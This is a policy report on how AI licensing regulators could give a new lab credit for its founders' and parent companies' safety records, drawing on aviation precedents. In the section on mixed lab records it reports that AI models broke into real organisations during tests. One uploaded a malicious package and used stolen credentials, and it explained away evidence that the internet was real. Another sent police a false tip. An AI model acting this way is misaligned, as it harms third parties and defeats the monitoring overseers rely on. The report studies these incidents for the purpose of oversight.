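# Inferring a New AI Lab's Safety Capability from the Records of Its Founders and Parent Companies

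## Why a new AI lab has no safety record to judge

A company needs a licence from a public authority to do some dangerous things, such as carry passengers by air or run a nuclear reactor. A licence for frontier AI would be permission to develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* applies "frontier" to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model loses the label as better ones arrive.

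A licensing body for AI labs is mostly hypothetical as of December 2026. If one existed, it would have to judge applicants above all on their safety capability, meaning their ability to find, assess and reduce the dangers of their own models, and to stop when they should. Part of this is visible in a lab's safety framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and for responding when a test shows danger. It is harder to see a lab's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how its people treat danger when nobody is checking. To judge both, an examiner would normally look at the lab's track record: which tests it ran before earlier releases, which incidents it reported, and whether it ever held a model back.

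A new lab can become dangerous before it has a track record. Training a powerful model takes money, computing power and skilled people, and a lab can have all of these before it releases anything. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had raised $1 billion by that September without a product.

A new AI lab comes with records from other organisations. Its founders and senior staff have usually worked at an established lab (the source lab). It may also have a parent company, which controls it, or investors that don't control it but have their own history in AI. Inherited credit is the weight a licensing body gives such records when it assesses an applicant. Regulators in aviation, banking, nuclear power and trucking have all had to decide how much inherited credit to allow.

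### Why the organisation matters as well as the model

A licensing body could try to avoid the problem by testing only the model. If the model passed, the history of the people who built it would hardly matter.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives one reason to doubt that this would work. It discusses triggers, the facts about a company or model that determine whether a set of rules applies. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a model-based trigger, covering models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning and to the computing time it spent on each answer. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and it would almost certainly have fallen outside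 the bill. The operations are also hard to count. A regulator has to decide, for example, whether to include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or used in a run that failed and restarted from a checkpoint.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the rules to the developer, based on something like its annual spending on AI research or computing power. This is entity-based regulation, and they point out that American law already works this way in insurance and financial services, where risky products also change quickly. They would also have regulators look at activities that aren't tied to a single model, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. Their argument is about which companies the rules should cover, and they take no position on how strict the rules should be or how to decide who deserves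 a licence.

In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that looking at one AI system at a time misses some dangers. Whether thieves can steal a model depends on how fast the company patches its software and whether staff open work accounts on personal phones. A company may also keep its strongest model for internal use, where a review required only for public launches would never cover it. And if a company has strong reasons to deceive, testing the system it hands over can't establish whether that is the real system. Brundage calls this the Volkswagen problem, after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently under emissions tests. He proposes an "organizational safety case", an argument with evidence about the company as a whole. The evidence would include independent evaluations of its security and signs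 that its safety culture is strong enough for staff to find and fix serious breaches of policy.

These arguments seem right, but they suggest that a new lab is even harder to judge. Brundage thinks the public ultimately cares whether a company stays within its stated limits on risk, and nobody can check that for limits the company adopted last month. He also recommends assessing organisations because they change slowly. Anthropic, for example, had publicly updated its safety framework at most four times over a period in which it launched more than four systems. A lab in its first year lacks this stability, and its headcount may triple during the assessment.

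### The law in December 2026

The United States has no statute that licenses AI developers, but commentators of different politics regard the arrangement under Executive Order 14409 as licensing in practice. The order, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order also asks companies to let the government examine new systems for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing".

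Later events cast doubt on the disclaimer. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps amount to a licensing regime. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the Center's right, uses the phrase "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

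The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, says the unknowns include which models the framework covers and who may see it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lab's history affects the decision. The public part of the arrangement concerns models. A new lab would already have a finished model when the arrangement applied to it, and the benchmark would measure what that model can do in a cyberattack.

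California's SB 53, which is in force, requires frontier developers to disclose information but not to obtain a licence. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. A lab that sells nothing has only the lighter duties, mainly publishing a report on each new model it deploys and reporting serious incidents.

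The most detailed federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July as H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported that the bill had five original cosponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that its sponsors drew it from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, so it would probably displace much of SB 53.

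The FRONTIER Act is some way from becoming law. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, so the Act had at best cleared committee by then. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but expected no quick result. If Congress does not enact the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The text is still worth reading closely because it shows how careful drafters handle a lab with no history.

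### A lab without revenue under the FRONTIER Act

The bill defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer's duties increase with its size, which the bill measures over the preceding 36 months, counting the developer "together with its affiliates". An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller.

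| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | Publish a report with each model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department |
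| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously |

A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier. A lab that has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years and sold nothing meets the spending test for a large developer but not the revenue test, so it needs no safety framework or audit. If it keeps its model in-house, it doesn't need the model report either, since only deployment triggers that. It would then only have to report incidents such as the theft of its model or a loss of control over it. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend its work, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

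If the same lab had a parent company whose other businesses took in $60 million over the same three years, their combined revenue would be above $50 million, and the lab would be a large frontier developer with every duty in the second row. If the parent instead had $20 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending of its own, the combined spending would be $10.5 billion, and the lab would be a very large frontier developer even with no customers. An investor that put $2 billion into the lab without gaining control would not change its category, because the investor's revenue would not be added to the lab's.

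The lab could also grow into the second tier by itself, though slowly. Suppose it starts selling on 1 January and takes in $10 million a month. Its revenue reaches $50 million at the end of May, which meets the threshold but does not exceed it, and $60 million at the end of June. It qualifies on 1 July and then has 90 days to publish its framework, by which time the public would have been using its model for almost nine months.

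Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger based on spending alone, which would have covered this lab before its first sale. The bill's drafters presumably added the revenue test to spare small firms, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small in the sense that matters for risk. Officials could not easily fix this later, because the bill would let them raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

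Read literally, the bill's definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", which would leave out a parent that holds the lab's shares directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, since the tiers would make little sense if such a parent were excluded. The bill also leaves "control" undefined, and a licensing body would need to settle both points before it could decide which records belong to whom.

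Affiliates matter in one other place in the House of Representatives bill, because an emergency order against a developer also binds its affiliates. A privately held large developer must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. No provision takes an affiliate's safety conduct into account. If two parent companies had the same revenue and spending, they would have the same effect on a new lab's obligations, even if one had tested carefully for a decade and the other had concealed a string of accidents. The bill has no rule on the founders' past conduct either. Such a rule would have little use, because the bill doesn't license developers. A large developer registers by filing its name, addresses, owners and contacts and paying a fee, and the Commerce Department can't refuse registration on safety grounds.

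### Two answers to the missing record

A licensing body would have that power, so it would have to decide whether to give a new lab credit for the records of its founders and parent companies. It could refuse, on the view that a record belongs only to the organisation that made it. But a lab can't build a record of safe frontier development without doing frontier development, and it couldn't do that without a licence. Refusing credit would therefore keep out capable newcomers, possibly including people who left their previous lab because they thought it was careless.

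If the licensing body instead treats a distinguished team or a reputable parent as good evidence that a lab is safe, it risks granting a licence on reputation alone. Well-known AI researchers are famous mostly for making models more capable, which is a different skill from noticing that a model is dangerous and stopping. Wrongly granting a licence is also worse than wrongly refusing one. A refusal deprives the public of some competition and perhaps a good lab, but the applicant can reapply the next year, whereas a wrongly granted licence may lead to the kind of harm that licensing exists to prevent.

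This dispute reflects a more general objection, which Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has raised at the Brookings Institution, that licensing favours companies already in the market. The usual reason is that an established firm can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over a large business and a newcomer can't. Cost matters less here, because a lab able to spend $1 billion on training can pay for an audit. But a new lab can't buy a track record, so a licensing body that insists on one protects incumbents more than any fee could. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at between five and ten. Inherited credit would make entry somewhat easier, though mainly for people who had worked at those same firms.

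The FRONTIER Act does take a middle course, but for auditors. It would license verification organisations partly on the qualifications of individuals, then judge them on their own results. Many of these organisations would have no record, because the trade is new. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its methods and the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work. The Commerce Department grants a licence if it finds the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. It must revoke the licence if models the organisation verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had flagged the fault and the developer failed to act.

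The same scheme would be riskier for developers. An auditor's mistake does harm only if the developer has also made one, whereas a developer's first bad result could be a catastrophe. A licensing body that applied the scheme to developers would have to learn more from the earlier record than a list of qualifications before granting a licence.

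## Establishing what the earlier record shows and whose it is

The examiner first splits the source lab's safety capability into parts and asks how each could have reached the applicant, because the parts move in different ways. For example, founders take their knowledge with them when they leave, but the source lab's test software stays on its servers. The examiner then checks whether the source lab's record was as good as it looks and how much of it was the founder's doing.

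### How each part could reach the applicant

| Part of safety capability | Where it sits at the source lab | How it could reach the applicant | Evidence that the applicant has it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge and judgement | In individual people | The people join | They find the flaws in an unfamiliar test while an examiner watches |
| Routines | In groups that work together | Rarely intact; the applicant has to rebuild them | Current staff take one of the applicant's own models through the whole process and catch a fault that the examiner planted |
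| Test tools and internal data | On the source lab's servers, as its property | Usually not at all; the applicant buys or rebuilds them | The tools run at the applicant and raise the alarm on models already known to be dangerous |
| Authority to stop a release | In the source lab's rules and chain of command | Not at all; the applicant has to create it | Binding documents name who can stop a release, and that person has used the power, at least in a drill |
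| Money and computing power | In the source lab's budget | From investors, a parent company or customers | Accounts and computing logs show what the safety team received |
| Culture | In habits that staff share | Partly, through early hires | Junior staff tell an examiner in private about problems they raised and what happened next |

The last column is needed because a founder's CV can only show that a part existed at the source lab.

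Knowledge and judgement move to a new lab most easily. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people who have it can't fully put it into words. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea, used the example of riding a bicycle. An experienced AI evaluator might see a low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge and suspect that the testers had prompted the model badly, without being able to state a rule for when to be suspicious. A written description of the founder's methods would leave out this kind of judgement, so the examiner has to watch the founder work on a new case.

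Routines are harder to move. A routine is a repeated way of working that belongs to a group and that no single member fully knows. In the classic account, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm retains its know-how mainly by using it. Each member knows their own job and how to read the signals other members send. This knowledge is in people's heads, but it produces results only because years of shared practice have taught them to respond to one another.

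Suppose a team at a large lab tests a model on dangerous tasks before release. An engineer notices that a tenth of the runs crashed and shouldn't count. A biologist then tells the release manager which of the remaining results are worrying, and the release manager takes this seriously because the biologist rarely worries. If the biologist and the release manager start a new lab, they can still work together, but the engineer stays behind, and they may never have known that anyone was checking for crashed runs.

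Nelson and Winter also considered how a firm copies its own routine to a second plant. The first plant serves as a template that staff can check when something goes wrong at the second. People who have left a company can't check the original, so they rebuild what they remember of the routine and guess at the rest. A wrong guess in a safety routine may not show until the routine fails.

Their account also treats a routine as partly a truce. People in a firm have conflicting interests, and a settled way of working keeps those conflicts from resurfacing every week. At an established lab, the product team may have accepted long ago that the safety team can hold back a model for two weeks. A new lab has no such settlement, so its safety team may have to win that argument for the first time in the month when the company most needs a product.

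Test tools and data usually stay with the source lab, which owns them. The applicant can rewrite the software, but it can't recreate years of results. In its September 2026 report on accidents during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic describes searching roughly 481 million transcripts of what its models wrote and did. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed them. A researcher who left Anthropic to start a lab might know exactly how to run such a search but wouldn't have the transcripts.

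Authority to stop a release can't transfer to a new lab, because it exists only in one company's rules, and some of the earlier labs barely have it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade nine AI companies, found that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Founders often have more power at their new company than they had at the old one. That helps if they were the ones who wanted to stop a release, but it may also mean that nobody at the new lab can overrule them when they want to go ahead.

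An applicant's money and computing power come from its funders, so the founders' past has little bearing on either. The examiner should look at how much of each the safety team can use, because a lab with $2 billion may still give that team too few chips to test a model properly.

People bring some of their old lab's culture with them, but hiring dilutes it. If 20 people from a careful lab start a company that grows to 200 within a year, nine in ten of its staff learned their habits elsewhere. Culture is also the part that outsiders measure worst. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its index, which relies on documented practices, may undervalue culture.

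### What a run of clean releases proves

The simplest argument for giving a founder credit is that the source lab released many models and none caused a catastrophe. Statisticians judge records like this with a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

To derive the rule, suppose every release has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe. The probability of n clean releases is then (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

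After 20 clean releases the bound is 3/20, or 15% (the exact formula gives 13.9%). The lab's true rate may be far lower, but the clean record alone can't rule out a rate of about one catastrophe in every seven releases, which no licensing body would accept. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 clean releases, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

Even this is too generous to the lab, because the releases aren't independent. Many of the same people build successive models, which pass many of the same tests. If all 20 passed tests that shared a blind spot, the record is closer to one trial than to 20. The risk per release also changes as models become more capable, so an examiner can learn little from a harmless 2023 chatbot about a model that can break into computer networks. And a founder may have worked at the source lab for only eight of the 20 releases. For those eight, the rule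 of three gives a bound of 37.5%, but it is less accurate for small samples, and the exact figure is 31%.

An examiner mostly wants to know whether the source lab was careful or careless, and a clean record is only weak evidence of which it was. Suppose a careful lab causes a catastrophe in 0.1% of its releases and a careless one in 2%. The careful lab has a 98% chance of getting through 20 releases without a catastrophe, and the careless lab has a 67% chance. The clean record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the lab is careful as if it is careless.

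Now suppose the examiner looks at what the lab did when tests gave worrying results, and that a careful lab delays the release 80% of the time and a careless one 20%. If the lab had three worrying results and delayed each time, that record has a probability of 51% for a careful lab and 0.8% for a careless one, a ratio of 64 to 1. These numbers are invented, but quite different ones would give the same pattern, because catastrophes are rare even at careless labs, whereas worrying test results occur at every lab.

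An examiner can therefore learn much more from records of practice, such as which tests a lab ran, which releases it delayed and which incidents it reported, than from the absence of disaster. But the examiner needs to see all the worrying results. A careless lab with 15 such results would delay three releases on average, and it could present only those three as its record.

Smaller accidents are also informative because they happen often enough to be counted. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11%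 to 35%. That interval is wide, but it gives a lower bound on the rate as well as an upper one, whereas any number of clean releases can give only an upper bound.

### The source labs' mixed records

The leading labs' records include both good and bad practice, often from the same week. Anthropic's reports are the most useful example because they are so detailed.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The models were given a fictional target to attack and told they had no internet access. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems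 installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The July report treated these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now says that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless in pursuing its task.

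The September report also added a fourth incident, from January. The original search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch with internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was about to investigate the first three incidents.

An examiner could credit Anthropic for searching its own files for these incidents, telling the affected organisations, correcting its first account within six weeks and publishing the transcript of the worst case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes changes made in response, including closer monitoring and stricter requirements for outside partners. But the company admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal the potential for misbehaviour this severe. When its researchers recreated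 one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One type of monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

In October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that the police learned of it only when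 Anthropic told them in October.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its new monitoring worked. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, pointed out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. An examiner couldn't tell from the report whether the problem was getting better or worse. The review was also unfinished, and the company expected to publish more cases.

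A lab that has reported no incidents may have had none, or it may never have searched hundreds of millions of transcripts to find them, so the lack of reports doesn't show that it is safer than Anthropic. The examiner should judge how often accidents happened separately from how well the lab found and disclosed them. A founder might deserve credit for finding and disclosing accidents even where their frequency looks bad.

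Someone who left Anthropic in June 2026 could truthfully have told a licensing body that they knew of no such break-in, although one had happened in January. A source lab's record can get worse after the founder leaves, so the examiner has to ask when the lab last searched its files and how thoroughly.

### Weakened pledges to pause

Some founders will cite their source lab's promises. The most important were pledges to pause development if a model came too close to a dangerous threshold, whatever competitors did. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided such pledges. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors, a retreat that one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its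 requirements in response to rivals, and Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in its earlier versions. These companies have the best grades in the institute's index.

The labs can reasonably argue that if a careful lab pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause that also binds their competitors, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. The Institute answers that these proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

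An examiner doesn't need to settle this dispute to judge inherited credit. A pledge is a statement about future conduct, and these pledges didn't last. Helping to write a pause pledge doesn't show that a founder would keep it. The examiner would learn more from what the founder did when colleagues proposed to weaken the pledge, and whether the founder had a say.

### Attributing the record to one person

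Founders tend to describe their past in the plural, as in "we delayed the model" or "we built the testing programme". For each important event, the examiner has to find out whether the founder personally made the decision, objected to it or only witnessed it.

Suppose a source lab finds in March that its new model helps novices with a difficult step in making a pathogen. It delays the release from 1 April to 20 May while engineers build a filter. Three people later leave to start separate companies, and each cites the delay in a licence application. The first, the head of testing, recommended the delay in a memo on 12 March. The second, the vice-president of research, signed the decision on 15 March. The third, an engineer, sat in the meeting and then built the filter.

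Judging by job titles alone, the vice-president has the best claim. But if the minutes show that the vice-president argued for releasing on time and signed only because the chief executive insisted, most of the credit for judgement belongs to the head of testing, and some to the chief executive, who isn't an applicant. The engineer has shown valuable skill at fixing a dangerous model, but no one knows whether the engineer would have stopped the release.

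A decision is the strongest evidence when the person had real authority and could have chosen otherwise. If a regulator had already forbidden a release, the person's signature on the delay proves very little. The examiner should also list the releases the person approved, including any that went badly, because founders will more readily remember the ones they stopped.

An objection is evidence of judgement even if it failed. It should date from before the outcome was known and identify the actual problem, since a general worry about speed can fit almost any accident. The examiner also needs to know how often the person objected. Suppose a lab made ten releases and one caused serious harm. Somebody who objected only to the harmful release has shown some ability to tell it apart from the others, because a single random objection would have had a 10% chance of picking it. Somebody who objected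 to nine of the ten would probably have caught it by luck. They may still be a good influence on a reckless company, but the record doesn't show that they can tell which releases are dangerous.

What the person did after losing the argument also matters. They might have asked for extra monitoring, taken the matter to the board or let it drop. None of these is always right, but each is some evidence of how they would behave when running a lab.

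A person who only witnessed an event deserves no credit for its outcome, but they may have learned from it. Someone who has watched a good release process for three years knows what one looks like. Witnessing an event can also count against a person if they saw a serious problem and told nobody who could act on it. The examiner shouldn't infer that they stayed quiet internally from their public silence, because confidentiality agreements may have prevented them from speaking publicly. Non-disparagement agreements can have the same effect, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for actively enforcing one.

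The best confirmation is a document from the time, such as minutes, a dated memo, test logs or the edit history of a safety framework. Later recollections are weaker, since people who lived through a success tend to remember supporting it. If the examiner has to rely on witnesses, the most useful is often someone who lost out because of the founder's decision, such as the product manager whose launch was delayed by seven weeks. Two co-founders who vouch for each other count for little more than one witness, because both want the same licence.

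A licensing body should also keep a register of the events it has given credit for. Several people can share in a good decision, but without a register, a single delay could help five companies get licensed without any examiner noticing.

### Why public information isn't enough

Almost none of the documents that would settle these questions are public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a problem even for judging a company as a whole, because public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The paper expects these gaps in public information to widen, partly because labs already withhold some details about weapons risks to avoid helping criminals.

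Their solution is an audit by independent experts with deep access to confidential material. The material they list includes governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power. All three would help attribute a record to a person. Governance records show who made a decision, and interviews can reveal objections that were left out of the minutes. The allocation of computing power shows whether a safety team that a founder claims to have built ever had the means to do its job. A lab's public report on a model, by contrast, normally presents the company's position and doesn't mention who disagreed.

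Brundage and colleagues also set out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception, but according to the paper, the top two levels aren't yet feasible. So even an examiner with good access would have to take some things on trust. An examiner reconstructing a decision from 2024 also can't watch it being made and depends on whatever the source lab kept.

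Recent events suggest that labs can open their files to outsiders when they want to. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would have the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff. The agreement for the investigation of the break-ins runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It also lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. The arrangement was useful before the investigation began, because staff discovered the January incident while preparing files for METR.

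Anthropic gains credibility if METR looks into its accidents, but a source lab has much less reason to cooperate over a former employee's application. Anthropic wouldn't benefit from helping a new competitor get a licence, and it might be embarrassed if its files showed that the competitor's founder had warned of an accident and been ignored. The licensing body therefore couldn't count on the source lab's consent. If it also licensed the source lab, that licence could require the lab to keep records of its major safety decisions and produce them on request.

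A review of the founder's earlier record would also have to protect the source lab's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An examiner could do the same and report only what the founder had decided or opposed. The examiner shouldn't ask founders to supply the documents. A founder who copied confidential safety files before leaving would probably have broken a contract, and would have shown a disregard for security that should worry a licensing body.

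Sometimes the examiner will have no records to read, perhaps because the source lab is in another country or deleted its messages after a year. The founder's account might still be true, but the examiner could not verify it, so the applicant would have to rely on what it could demonstrate with its own staff and models.

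## Examining founders and senior staff

Once an examiner has worked out what a founder did at the source lab, the licensing body has to decide what the founder may do at the new one. Airline and bank regulators have long made similar decisions. They consider whether a person is fit for a particular post, and they check the company's systems separately.

### The managers a US airline must have

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a scheduled airline to fill certain management posts. The current rule, section 119.65 of the aviation regulations, is in the eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, part of the government's online copy of federal regulations. An airline needs a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector, all full-time. The FAA may accept fewer or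 different posts if the airline shows that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety. Section 119.67, also in the eCFR, sets the minimum experience. For an airline with large aircraft it comes to this:

| Post | Certificate | Minimum experience |
|---|---|---|
| Director of operations | Airline transport pilot | 3 of the last 6 years managing flights with operational control, plus 3 years as captain |
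| Chief pilot | Airline transport pilot | 3 years as captain in the same category of aircraft |
| Director of maintenance | Mechanic | 3 of the last 6 years maintaining or repairing aircraft, with 1 year as a supervisor and 1 year responsible for returning aircraft to service |
| Chief inspector | Mechanic, for at least 3 years | 3 years maintaining different types of large aircraft, including 1 as an inspector, with 1 year as a supervisor |
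| Director of safety | None specified | None specified |

The FAA often doesn't count old experience. Someone who last managed flights ten years ago can't become director of operations without an exception, however distinguished they were. The managerial experience must also come from a post with operational control, so a decade of advising the person in charge wouldn't count. The FAA can grant an exception to someone with comparable experience, and it can withdraw the exception at any time.

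Oddly, the director of safety needs no minimum number of years of experience, though that post is closest to what an AI regulator would care about. The person must still meet a general standard of training, experience and expertise. Perhaps the FAA found it easier to count a pilot's years as captain than to say how many years produce good judgement about risk.

The general standard also applies to anyone in a position to exercise control over the airline's operations, so a famous founder can't avoid it by leaving the five posts to other people. Each of these people must fully understand the parts of the airline's own manual that concern their job, which they can't learn from experience elsewhere.

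The FAA checks résumés and references to confirm that candidates have the minimum experience. According to the FAA's *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*, candidates who have only the minimum should give their work history in months as well as years. This is sensible because "2019 to 2021" on a CV could mean three years or 14 months.

Under section 119.39 of the eCFR, *Issuing or denying a certificate*, the FAA may deny an airline's application because of the record of a manager or owner. It may do so if the airline gives a key post to someone who controlled an operator whose certificate was revoked, or who held a similar post there, or if one of the airline's owners had a similar stake in such an operator. In each case, the person must have "materially contributed" to the revocation. For example, if an airline lost its certificate because it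 had falsified pilot training records, its chief inspector could probably work elsewhere without trouble, but the FAA could refuse a new airline that gave a key post to the manager who ordered the falsification.

The rules contain no equivalent reward for a good record. A director of operations qualifies for the post with the same years of service whether they come from an excellent airline or a mediocre one.

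### The Department of Transportation's fitness test

An airline also needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department. The department's *U.S. Air Carriers* sets out a three-part test. The department first considers whether the managers have enough business and aviation experience, individually and as a team, for the kind of flying proposed. It then checks that the company understands its start-up costs and can raise the money, which a third party must verify before the authority takes effect. Finally, it looks for a history of safety violations or consumer fraud by the company, its owners or its managers, or other signs that they won't obey the law.

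The last part can matter even when the offence had nothing to do with flying. Scott Beale was chief executive of Aerodynamics Incorporated, a small charter airline, and owned 80 percent of its ultimate parent company. In June 2014 the airline applied to run scheduled flights between Youngstown, Ohio, and Chicago. The next month, a jury found that he had committed fraud by citing a revenue contract that didn't exist to get $500,000 from an investor. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2015) proposed to reject the application and revoke the airline's existing charter certificates, reasoning that Beale controlled the airline and had shown disregard for the law.

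The airline made matters worse by not reporting the verdict, which the department learned about from the press in November. Applicants have to disclose any charges of fraud, felony, antitrust violations or deceptive business practices from the past ten years, and keep that information up to date. According to Business Journal Daily's *DOT encouraged but wants more info from ADI*, a follow-up letter in February traced the findings to Beale's involvement, which meant that one person's record had put the whole company's authority at risk.

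Managers can also fail through inattention. In *Boston-Maine Airways Corp. v. United States Department of Transportation*, a federal appeals court in 2009 considered an airline that had given the department badly inaccurate financial data. The court accepted that senior managers knew or should have known that the department was relying on the data, and that in either case they had shown a lack of competence and of respect for the rules. The department didn't have to prove which was true. An AI examiner could apply the same reasoning to a research chief who says they didn't know their lab was misreporting its test results.

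### Breeze Airways

David Neeleman had about as good a record as an airline founder can have when he started Breeze Airways. Dudley's *New Utah-based airline gets federal approval for takeoff* counts Breeze as his fifth airline, after Morris Air, WestJet, JetBlue and Azul. How regulators treated Breeze therefore gives some idea of the most a founder's record can achieve under American rules.

Breeze applied to the Department of Transportation on 7 February 2020. That July, it asked to take over the certificate of Compass Airlines, which had stopped flying in April. AirlineGeeks' *Compass Airlines, Breeze Aviation File to Transfer DOT Certificate* quotes Breeze's argument that it would get through FAA certification more efficiently with Compass's "manuals, resources, and processes". Neeleman had said earlier that year that there was no greater teacher than experience, and he had hired industry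 veterans to run the company, but Breeze evidently still thought Compass's paperwork would save it time. A company's routines depend partly on manuals, which a founder can't reproduce from memory.

Breeze eventually received a certificate through its own application. According to ch-aviation's *DOT tentatively grants scheduled authority to Breeze Airways*, the company supplied further clarifications in late 2020, and the department then found that it met the financial, ownership and personnel requirements. Neeleman held 35.8 percent of the shares. Casey reported in *US clears Breeze Airways for launch* that Breeze had raised about $83 million in August 2020. The department issued a tentative approval in late February 2021, allowed two weeks for objections and, according to AIN's *DOT Clears Neeleman's Breeze Airways for Launch* (2021), made the order final on 10 March. The final order, issued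 13 months after Breeze applied, called the company "fit, willing, and able" to run scheduled domestic flights.

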